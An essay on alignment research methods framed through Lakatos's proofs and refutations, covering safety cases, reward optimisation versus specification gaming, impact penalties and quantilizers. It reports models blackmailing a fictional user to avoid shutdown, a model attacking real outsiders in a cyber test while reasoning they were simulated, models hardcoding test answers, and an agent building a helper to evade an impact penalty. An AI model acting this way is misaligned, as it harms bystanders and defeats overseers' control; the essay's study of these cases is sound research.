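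ARC's present plan is to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour, use the explanation to predict when the network would behave dangerously, and train it to avoid this. Christiano says the plan rests mainly on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, and he thinks this is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was. He gives the second less than even odds, which makes it the obvious one for a critic to attack first.

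*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the plan, describes another possible counterexample. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no practical analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights, the adjustable numbers set by training, could be scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's answer is to watch the training and record each structure as it appears. This replaces one unproven assumption, that researchers can find the structure in the finished weights, with another, that they can find it as it forms. The same account says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying such structure and using it to predict behaviour.

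### Builder and breaker

ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI to reveal what it knows) presents this way of working as a dialogue between a *builder*, who makes proposals, and a *breaker*, who looks for counterexamples. Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) treats this as a cooperative game in which both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe. The builder tries not to overlook a proposal that would work, and the breaker tries not to accept one that would fail.

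Demski wants the builder to produce a *robust* argument, which has these properties:

- It clearly states its assumptions.
- Each assumption is as plausible as possible.
- It uses as few assumptions as possible.
- Each step of reasoning is sound.
- Its conclusion is a meaningful guarantee of safety.

An example Demski admires is the *quantilizer*. It starts from a source of plans that people already trust, such as what a human would ordinarily do, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of them. This makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. So if a plan from the trusted source has probability p of causing a catastrophe, then for the quantilizer

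probability of catastrophe ≤ p/q

If p is one in a million and q is 1%, the risk is at most one in 10,000. The argument does not need a list of possible catastrophes, and it depends explicitly on p being small. A smaller q makes the system choose more selectively, but it also raises the upper bound on the risk, which reaches 1 and guarantees nothing once q is as small as p.

One of the breaker's two jobs is to show that an assumption is implausible by describing a plausible case in which it is false. This loosely corresponds to looking for a local counterexample. In Lakatos's classroom, a single triangle in the middle of the network is enough to refute the lemma about removing triangles, but in Demski's game a counterexample may only make an assumption less probable. If the builder assumes that at least one of ten coins will land heads, the breaker can answer that all ten might land tails.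 The chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if the result would be a catastrophe. With billions of coins, the builder could ignore that possibility. Demski adds that an improbable counterexample may still matter if it suggests many others, because together they may be too probable to ignore.

The breaker's other job is to find a hole in the reasoning by describing a case that seems to satisfy every assumption but ends badly. Gamma's cylinder exposed such a hole in Cauchy's proof. The builder can reply by stating a further assumption, which is how the class dealt with its hidden lemmas. Demski also allows the builder to reply with a more detailed argument from the existing assumptions. This can work only if the case actually violates one of them, because if a case satisfies them all and still ends badly, no argument from those assumptions can show that the method is safe.

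Demski thinks the breaker should look for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. A small technical objection is a good sign for the builder, because it suggests that the breaker could not find anything wrong with the main idea. (Or the breaker may sense that the plan is doomed without being able to say why.)

*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), by a researcher who writes as TsviBT, recommends that they play this game five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI with a human's breadth of abilities. TsviBT tells beginners to start with complete proposals for safe AGI, because people who work only on components may not notice when each component relies on another to solve the hard part.

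TsviBT also recommends generalising boldly from each failure, for example by claiming that no proposal can work unless it has some feature X, and then trying to refute that claim. The general lesson then becomes a conjecture to test against counterexamples. This would help stop breakers from assuming that an objection that defeated one proposal defeats them all. TsviBT had worked on the problem for about ten years but gives no evidence that this approach succeeds, so the advice is one experienced researcher's opinion about how people should work.

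### When the argument fails but the method may work

A local counterexample can defeat a safety argument and leave its conclusion standing, as Gamma's triangle did with Cauchy's proof. Suppose developers reward an AI system only when it does what they intend, and argue as follows:

1. The system earns high reward throughout training.
2. Any system that earns high reward throughout training has learned to pursue what its developers intend.
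3. Therefore this system pursues what its developers intend.

A breaker can refute the second step by describing a system that understands the feedback process and whose only goal is high reward. This system earns as much reward in training as one with the intended goal, but might later tamper with the reward signal, which researchers call *wireheading*. Demski points out that readers often mistake this objection for a prediction that systems trained by reward will wirehead. The breaker claims only that the rewards do not rule it out, so the argument fails even though the developers may still get the system they wanted.

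The alignment researcher Alex Turner gave a possible example in a comment on Demski's essay. In it, developers first train a network to imitate recorded behaviour, then reward it for approaching a diamond but not for approaching other objects. Turner conjectured that the network would not yet have a detailed model of its own training, so the rewards would strengthen its interest in diamonds before it could develop an interest in reward. If he is right, the method works in this case even though the general argument for it is invalid.

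Demski was doubtful because a large enough network might already contain a part that pursues reward, and training would then have to favour the diamond-seeking part over it. Turner suggested finding out which concepts a network uses early in training and checking how the rewards affect them. Demski accepted experiments as a legitimate move for the builder, but questioned how much researchers can learn about much more capable systems from results on today's. Researchers cannot check a claim about an AI system that does not exist yet in the way Lakatos's pupils could still check the formula for the cube by counting.

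The builder can also look for a better argument. A system ordinarily receives rewards only for situations it is actually in, so it never gets evidence against the hypothesis that a high reward is all that matters. Demski describes a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues to let people rate hypothetical situations as well. People could then give a low rating to a situation in which the system tampers with its own rewards. The breaker can still object that the system might learn to manipulate the people giving the ratings.

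A conclusion is less vulnerable if it does not depend on a single argument. Demski suggests measuring the safety margin by counting how many assumptions could fail while at least one complete argument for safety survives. Suppose one argument uses assumptions A and B, a second uses B and C, and a third uses A and C. If any one assumption fails, one argument survives, but if two fail, none does, so the safety margin is 1. Demski warns that people can inflate this number by counting weak arguments, and that alignment research does not yet have even one argument that would give a margin of 0.

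Safety engineers do a formal version of this work. They write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system meets its safety requirements, and look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt that argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. These resemble global and local counterexamples, but an engineer can have reason to doubt a claim without having found a case that refutes it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to record defeaters and reports that it exposed hidden assumptions in two case studies.

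*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) requires safety teams to refute each defeater or else change the argument, the AI system or both. Lakatos's pupils did not have the option of changing the system, because even if they redefined "polyhedron", V − E + F would still not equal 2 for the picture frame.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety case that builds on an earlier one from Google DeepMind. One of its claims is that AI agents under human oversight cannot cause harm unless they are as stealthy as the most capable humans. The defeater listed for this claim is that an AI might not need stealth if it acted too fast for its overseers to respond. A table in the paper marks this defeater as unresolved and high in severity. The table also lists several objections that would defeat an argument resting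 only on the AI's inability to cause harm, but they matter less here because the case relies heavily on control mechanisms and other safeguards.

The same work warns against treating an open defeater as evidence that the safety case will fail. This warning is reasonable if the other safeguards do not depend on the doubtful assumption. But if overseers react too slowly, every safeguard that relies on them to step in will fail.

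## When do proposers deny that the counterexample counts?

Someone who hears a failure story about an alignment proposal can question the story instead of the proposal. They may object that the story contradicts itself, describes a failure the proposer never claimed to prevent, or presents harmless behaviour as dangerous. The second objection resembles Lakatos's monster-barring, and the third resembles his monster-adjustment.

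Such replies are sometimes correct. The Olympiad participants who pictured the windmill with a single sail had misread the problem, as anyone could confirm by rereading it. But *Mathematical Monsters* warns that monster-adjustment can dismiss a difficulty without explaining it, which delays a fix. A good way to tell whether a denial is legitimate is to see whether it commits the person making it to a prediction that others can check. Each of Delta's redefinitions implied that no further counterexample would turn up, but when one did, he wrote another definition.

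### A failure story that contradicted itself

In Christiano's camera story, an AI system wins high ratings by faking the video that people use to judge its plans. *Imitative generalization* is a proposal meant to prevent this. Ordinary training searches for any model of the world that predicts the data well, even one nobody could understand. Imitative generalization would search only among models that a person can understand, perhaps with the help of AI assistants. The model would have to seem plausible to the person and let them predict the data, such as the next pixel of a video. Its proposers hope that someone with such a model could work out whether a plan involves tampering with the cameras.

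Christiano then imagined an AI that models the world atom by atom. It predicts what people will do by simulating their atoms, and it reads the video data directly off the simulated computer that stores it. Matching its predictions would require all the facts about the atoms. Adding facts about larger things, such as which arrangements of atoms amount to a hacked camera, would not improve the predictions. It would only make the model less probable at the outset, because every extra claim is another chance to be wrong. The search would therefore favour a model that omits these larger facts, which are the ones the person needs to know.

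Christiano found that this story was impossible. The computer running the simulation is part of the world it simulates, so it would have to track every atom that makes up its own memory, and storing the position of one atom takes many atoms.

Lakatos's class could reject some supposed polyhedra for the same kind of reason. Suppose a pupil claimed that a solid had 5 vertices, 7 edges and 5 faces, so that V − E + F = 3. At least three straight edges meet at every corner of a solid, so five corners need at least 15 edge-ends, but seven edges have only 14. The class could dismiss this counterexample without redefining any terms, because no such solid exists.

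Christiano's relief was temporary, because an AI that has to reason approximately about some parts of the world could still do so in terms of things much smaller than people usually think about, or in terms that are simple but alien to us. Nothing in the data would then force the search to include a translation into human terms, so the original difficulty returns. He concluded that this version of the counterexample could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the proposal.

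Christiano's rejection of the first story still does well on the four tests. The limit on self-simulation applies to every computer, so his reason for the rejection didn't depend on wanting to save imitative generalization. He identified the impossible step, and he did not have to narrow the proposal. The rejection also suggested a claim that could be false, that the problem would disappear once the AI no longer simulated everything. He checked the claim and it was false. He knew which detail of the story to change because he had identified the impossible one.

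Many people reject Christiano's stories on the looser ground that they are unrealistic. He agrees that no real neural network will learn to simulate physics from the bottom up. But he doubts that a method that fails on such simple reasoning would work on messier reasoning, since he has seen no proposal that relies on that messiness to be safe. He asks anyone who finds a story too strange to say which assumption about the world it violates, and why being unrealistic excuses the misalignment. This is fair, because others can then examine the assumption.

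### A definition that leaves out mistakes

Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what an employer wants but may still get things wrong. An AI that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug because it has misread a chart has made a mistake, but it is not misaligned under this definition.

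Christiano's definition of alignment excludes a class of failures, as Delta's definition excluded the hollow cube, but it also excludes some successes. Locking an AI in a secure box might keep everyone safe, yet Christiano does not count that as alignment, because it does nothing about what the AI is trying to do. Someone who only wanted to protect a claim from counterexamples would have no reason to exclude cases that support it.

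Christiano wanted to separate problems that may need different solutions. He had no strong view on whether "alignment" was the right word, but he wanted some word for the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing, as distinct from working out what the right thing is. This separation has a good practical reason: a more capable AI should make fewer honest mistakes, but it is more dangerous if it is working against its operator. Like the reasons for most of the definitions Werndl examined, this one does not come from a proof.

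Critics objected that others already used "alignment" more broadly, and they felt that adopting the narrow sense meant tacitly agreeing with Christiano about which problems should have priority. Some of the failures the definition excludes are serious. For example, an AI that sincerely wants to help would be aligned under this definition, but it could still cause a disaster by giving its operator a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

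Delta never offered a new word for his shrinking class of polyhedra, but Christiano used the more specific term *intent alignment* in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The extra word addresses much of the complaint about wording because it makes clear that the claim is only about what the AI is trying to do.

The definition passes the test of independent reason. It isn't a claim about any particular method, so the other tests apply only once somebody uses it to defend one. Suppose a developer promises that a training method is safe, hears about a disaster it could cause, and replies that this would be incompetence, not misalignment. That reply is monster-barring, and it gives up much of the original promise of safety without finding any fault in the argument for the method.

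Proposers can make the reply defensible by adding a prediction. If the AI did harm only because it misunderstood its situation, it should behave differently once it has the facts, and researchers can test this by supplying them.

### Seeking reward or gaming the task

Many researchers expected that an AI trained by reward would come to want the reward itself and seize control of the reward signal if it could. Alex Turner thought that some of them, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, were treating this as true by definition. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza and take the reward. Turner argued that training would not produce agents that care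 mainly about reward, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and a network can change in this way without representing or valuing the reward.

AI models then began to reward hack often. For example, they would write the expected test answers into a program instead of making the program work. People asked Turner whether this refuted him. In a later essay on his website, TurnTrout, he answers that it does not, because people have used "reward hacking" for two different things since a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. One is *reward optimization*, as when an AI overwrites its reward function so that it always returns the highest possible number. The other is *specification gaming*, which means finding an unintended way to do what earns reward, as when an AI writes in the test answers. Turner says that people have observed "basically pure specification gaming", and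 that his essay was never about that.

This sounds like the "I meant" reply that Lakatos's Teacher refused to give. Turner has better evidence of what he meant than Delta or Alpha had. His 2022 essay opens with a quotation about maximising a "numerical reward signal". When the researcher John Wentworth later complained that an AI in one of Turner's proposals might game its specification, Turner did not cite the essay, although he cites it very often. He also admits that he had drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had been wrong before he remembered that they concerned something else.

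Turner supports the claim itself with Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* experiment, in which researchers tried to nudge Claude, step by step, towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the training did not produce much tampering, but an AI could care about reward and still earn it without tampering. Turner grants that nobody can reliably test for this. Even when a model's written reasoning mentions getting more reward, "reward" may just be a loose term for doing well.

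Turner has also withdrawn the argument behind his diamond-seeking network example, which was that an agent early in training knows too little about reward to develop an interest in it. Language models have read about reward before this stage of training begins, so the argument does not apply to them. Partly for this reason, he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did before.

He still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously, and he says what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a result showing an AI system that meets three conditions:

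- When it has to choose, it takes reward without task completion more than 70% of the time, across many kinds of task.
- The behaviour came from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that told the system to maximise reward.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

A second prediction is about whether such behaviour would still appear in a system that had not learned the idea from texts about misbehaving AI.

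Unlike Delta, Turner described in advance a monster that he would accept as a counterexample. But the third condition is stricter than his own account of reward optimization, which includes choosing ordinary actions because they bring reward. An AI that cared only about reward and never tampered with the signal would be a counterexample to the essay but would not refute the prediction. The attempted hack of Hugging Face that Christiano mentions does not settle the matter, since one incident cannot show a reliable preference across many tasks.

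Another dispute is over how much the essay covers. Turner wrote in a note added in September 2023 that it is about *model-free policy gradient* methods, which try out actions and make the rewarded ones more likely, without planning ahead. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to the essay, the writer gwern had argued that reward is the target for a broad range of other training algorithms. A further objection is that the essay's claim could fail even for policy gradient methods, because they might produce a network that has itself learned to plan how to get reward.

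Turner's distinction passes the first test, because the two behaviours differ and he had already separated them in his older text. It also identifies the critics' mistake, which was to infer from one meaning of a word to the other. It does less well on content, because the essay doesn't cover specification gaming and so gives no reassurance to a programmer whose AI assistant has just faked its test results.

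### "It was only playing a role"

In May 2025 Anthropic researchers gave AI models access to a fictional user's emails. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts that the emails showed he planned to deactivate the model and was having an affair. All the models tried in some way to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

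Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said the researchers had arrived at this scenario by closing off options until the harmful one looked best. If a model found a harmless way out, such as emailing the chief executive, they added a line saying that the chief executive was on a plane. Lynch pointed out that the model could always have accepted being replaced. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, replied that it is easy to steer a model towards a result that makes headlines. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* quotes Joseph Howley, a classicist at Columbia University, who called the models "cooperative role-playing systems".

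A more detailed criticism came from inside the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could use language, but found from the recordings that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. Summerfield and colleagues complain that many studies of scheming likewise rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions and have no clear theory of what they are looking for. They say they want better methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

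Whether the blackmail scenario is a good counterexample depends on the claim. It refutes the claim that these models would never blackmail anyone, however contrived the emails were, just as a polyhedron that nobody would build can refute Euler's conjecture. We learn little from it about how often models would do so in an ordinary office. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, told Transformer that the important questions are how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely, and what mechanism produces it. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends artificial scenarios as a way to begin answering these questions, because researchers can use them to map which framings lead to which behaviour.

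Howley's remark about role-playing is a form of monster-adjustment, because Howley accepts that the model wrote the threat but reinterprets it as a performance. This may correctly explain where the behaviour came from. IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* reports that Anthropic later investigated the behaviour and blamed science fiction. But a model that has learned a villain's part from stories might also play it when the emails are real. The role-playing explanation is reassuring only if it implies that the model would stop when it had good evidence that real people were involved.

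### Telling the model that the target is real

An incident in July 2026 let researchers test a prediction of this kind, though with a different model and different misconduct. AISI had asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

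Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that when AISI first disclosed the incident, it did not know how far the model had believed this. The programmer Simon Willison blamed the set-up, calling the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet connection and the missing safeguards. These conditions explain why the model could reach real people, but they explain less well why it tried, since the other 34 runs had the same conditions and no unsanctioned action.

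*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes how AISI replayed the incident offline. In long tasks, a model periodically receives a summary of its own earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They also added up to 16 clarifications stating or implying that the software's maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue the task, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer.

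With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. But when it carried on with the task, the clarifications did not change how often it attacked. With all 16, it continued in every run, though the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing. An explicit instruction not to attack had a much larger effect, but the model still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

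The simplest version of the role-playing defence therefore fails for this model, because evidence that the target was real did not stop it. A defender could reply that the replay was itself a simulation, so the model may have taken the clarifications as part of the fiction. That is possible, but if the model can treat any evidence of a real victim as fiction, the role-playing explanation no longer gives us any reason to expect better behaviour towards real victims, such as the maintainer in July.

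Another defence uses Christiano's distinction between trying and succeeding. Perhaps Mythos 5 was trying to stay within the rules and was wrong about who was real. Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the maintainer was real and found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in its mistaken answers. One was that the maintainer wasn't real because they used AI coding tools, though many human programmers do. Another cited the date, 2026, as evidence, though that was the correct year. A third was circular: no legitimate exercise would involve attacking an outsider, so the maintainer must belong to the exercise.

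Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes favour the other conclusion. Mythos 5 also produced more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them well. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they admit that their evidence about training is indirect. Anthropic found a similar bias in a separate set of incidents, where Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet.

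The replay addresses several of the complaints that Summerfield and colleagues, from the same institute, had made a year earlier. It varies one thing at a time, compares several models, and tests a specific hypothesis about why the model attacked. One result for the other models depended on the wording of a question. When the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models answered yes and still frequently attacked when they resumed the task. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this mismatch between answer and behavior was clear in only three models, including Mythos 5.

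### Fewer attacks or better recognition of tests?

AISI also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios to find out whether the July incident was an isolated case. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for not attacking |
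|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

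Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, while each successive OpenAI model attacked more often than the one before. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than it looks, because that model mostly held back when an attack seemed impractical. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

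People usually call a test contrived when a model fails it, but the objection applies equally when a model passes. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The newer models may have behaved well because they recognised the test, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to better alignment. They also advise evaluators to take misconduct seriously even when a model says its surroundings are simulated, since models sometimes say this during real use. OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

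The two explanations of the improvement predict different results. If the newer models are better aligned, they should also leave outsiders alone in tests they do not recognise as tests. If they have only become better at spotting tests, the attacks should return once the simulations are convincing enough. AISI is now working to make them more realistic.

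## When do proposers narrow the claim to stay clear of the counterexample?

Some proposers accept that a failure story is a real counterexample and narrow their claim to avoid it. Lakatos calls this exception-barring. In his classroom, the student Beta first lists exceptions and then restricts the claim to convex solids. Alignment research has a fairly close match for each method. Researchers who tried to define the side effects an AI should avoid had to revise the definition whenever someone found a new exception. Others gave up much of what a powerful AI could do and stayed close to behaviour that people already trust.

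### Penalties for side effects

Suppose designers reward a robot for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot walks through it. The designers could subtract points for broken vases, but the robot might then knock over a lamp. If they kept adding a penalty for each new object, they would be in Beta's position, with a list that may never be complete.

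Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for one general *impact penalty* instead. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is a state of the world used for comparison, d measures how far the current state departs from it, and β sets how much the departure matters. A penalty of this form is more flexible than a ban on irreversible actions. An agent that earns a large reward for making an omelette will still break the eggs, but it won't walk through a vase to save a second or two, because the penalty outweighs the time saved.

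The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a *gridworld*, a tiny simulated world where the agent moves one square at a time. The agent has to reach a goal square in a sushi restaurant while a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

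The next baseline was *inaction*, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer has a reason to interfere. But this baseline fails in another gridworld, where the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. To avoid this penalty, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

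Alex Turner and colleagues had suggested a third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, which compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Under this baseline, the agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, and putting it back does not cancel the penalty. But the baseline misses delayed damage. Putting a vase on the belt breaks nothing at that step, and by the time the vase breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulated both states forward, assuming the agent did nothing further, and compared the two futures.

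They also had to choose the distance d. A simple measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. But one broken vase makes a return impossible, and so do a hundred, so the penalty is the same for both. *Relative reachability* instead counts everything that the agent has put out of reach:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) is 0 if the agent cannot get from x to s, and closer to 1 the faster it can get there. In a third gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing the box into a corner is quicker, but pushing it aside leaves far more states reachable, and this measure makes the agent do that.

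The table shows how each baseline performed with the version of relative reachability that also penalises delays. A score of 1 is ideal, and 0 indicates the unwanted behaviour.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Starting state | 0 | High | High |
| Inaction | High | 0 | High |
| Stepwise inaction | High | High | High |

An agent with no penalty fails only in the box world. In the other two, the penalty caused the failure, so those cases are counterexamples to earlier repairs and not to the original agent. The high scores are also somewhat inflated, because for each penalty Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that did best by the designers' true preferences, which the agent could not see. Designers who could measure their true preferences outside a gridworld would have little need for an impact penalty.

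This work is better than Beta's list in one important way. Each time, the researchers replaced the part of the penalty that had caused the failure, and the replacement applied to every task instead of making an exception for the sushi task. But they had no argument that the latest version would be the last. They called avoiding the known failures a bare minimum and described another failure themselves. If the agent is driving on a winding road, the default of doing nothing leads to a crash at any moment. Spilling coffee in the car is therefore not penalized, because the crash would have spilled it too. A better default would be to keep following the road, but it is hard to define such a default for every task.

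### Measuring power instead of damage

Turner's own penalty is *attainable utility preservation*, which he and his colleagues presented in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). As he explained on AXRP, it starts from a partial goal such as "Cross the room" and subtracts a penalty for changing how well the agent could achieve other goals. The designers invent a set of these other goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could achieve goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. The penalty for an action is

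|Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, nothing)| + |Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, nothing)| + …

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even random invented goals were enough to prevent side effects in simple environments, without anyone specifying what counts as a side effect. A box stuck in a corner, for example, blocks every goal that needs the box somewhere else.

There is an independent reason for this change. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so an agent that gains them should incur a penalty even if its designers never imagined how it would. The penalty should therefore discourage an AI from seizing power as well as from breaking vases, and critics could test this new consequence.

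Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* collects ways for an agent to get round such penalties. The simplest appears in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, where an agent has to press a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. There are teleporters along the way, and reaching one would make the agent very powerful in this small world, because it could then jump anywhere. The penalty uses one invented goal, standing on a red button that the agent can reach only by teleporting. How well the agent could achieve this goal depends on its distance from the nearest teleporter. The penalty works so far, since a large enough one makes the agent zigzag down the corridor and always stay two moves away from the nearest teleporter.

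Suppose the agent can build a helper from parts lying nearby. The agent stays two moves from a teleporter while it builds, so its own ability to reach the red button never changes and it incurs no penalty. Once the helper is finished, the agent stands still forever, which by definition incurs no penalty either. The helper walks into a teleporter, jumps to the blue button and presses it, and the agent collects the reward. This is worth doing whenever the agent's own walk would take at least three turns longer than building the helper.

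The helper refutes the easily overlooked lemma that an agent can cause large effects only by becoming more powerful itself. The formula measures what the agent could do but ignores what the helper could do, because the agent has given up control of the helper. A commenter on Armstrong's post called this the "primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement".

Turner then dropped the invented goals and penalised the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal, since that is why it would want power. Armstrong answered that the agent could program the helper so that pausing for a step never changed the agent's prospects, which again let the agent build it without penalty. Turner largely agreed, but he still expected a fix, because people had declared his penalty doomed several times before and each problem had turned out to be a matter of design. Armstrong had spent years building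 impact penalties and breaking them, and expected this one to fail for a superintelligence. Both were drawing on much the same record of faults and repairs, which is encouraging if the number of faults is finite but is also what we would see if there were always another.

The work did not converge, and most of it stopped. Turner moved on to other topics and wrote in 2024 that he had imagined AI developing through robotics, but it had taken a different path. Some also doubted how useful success would be. According to *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, we need low impact if people can build an AI that would transform the world, have all decided not to, and mainly worry about doing it by accident. That would be an unusual situation. Overman and Bayati (2026) found another use for the formula. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, they replace the invented goals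 with scores from several overseers and adjust the weight of the penalty as the system runs, which keeps the long-run rate of observed bad outcomes near a chosen limit.

### The nearest uncovered case

Beta's list of exceptions failed when Alpha happened to think of a crested cube, which the list didn't cover. Polyhedra have no tendency to cluster in the gaps of such a list, but an AI that maximises its reward minus a penalty searches for gaps in what the penalty covers.

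Suppose an AI's best plan is harmful and scores 100, a slight variation on that plan scores 99, and the best harmless plan scores 60. The designers notice the first plan and subtract 50 points from it, so the AI chooses the variation. If they penalise that too, it chooses the next variation, and it reaches the harmless plan only when penalties have brought every harmful plan below 60. A better optimiser considers more plans, so it is more likely to find a harmful one that the designers missed. A weak optimiser's good behaviour is poor evidence that they missed none, because it may not have been able to find them.

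A patch could still work if all the harmful plans share some feature and the penalty measures it correctly, because no harmful variation would then escape the penalty. Turner hoped that gaining power was such a feature. The helper example showed that his formula did not measure it correctly, but did not rule out that a better formula could.

### Retreating to what people already do

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer searches less hard by picking at random from the best-scoring fraction q of what a trusted source, such as a person, would do. Like Beta's retreat to convex solids, this gives up a broad claim for a narrow one. Beta could not prove that his narrower claim was safe from counterexamples, but Taylor proved a bound on the quantilizer's expected harm.

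Write D(a) for the probability that the trusted source takes action a. The quantilizer throws away everything outside the top fraction q and scales up what remains by 1/q, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. An action on the borderline may lose part of its share. As Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves in detail, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) therefore satisfies

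Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

for every action. Let c(a) be the harm that action a causes, which is never less than 0. If we multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions, we get

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted source

If c(a) is the probability that action a causes a catastrophe, this becomes the limit p/q that Demski admires.

The proof makes no assumption about how the score goes wrong. As a worst case, suppose the trusted source has a million equally likely plans, exactly one of them is catastrophic, and the score ranks that one first.

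| q | Plans the quantilizer picks from | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | Certain |

In the last row, the quantilizer is an ordinary maximiser. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, adds that quantilizing is the best of the strategies that stay within the same cost limit.

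The announcement also discusses agents that build other agents as helpers. An agent that only tries to do well enough might build a maximiser, because a maximiser would certainly do well enough. A quantilizer probably would not build one if the trusted source hardly ever does. The bound covers this plan as it covers every other rare plan, so nobody has to define what a helper is, which is an advantage over the impact penalties.

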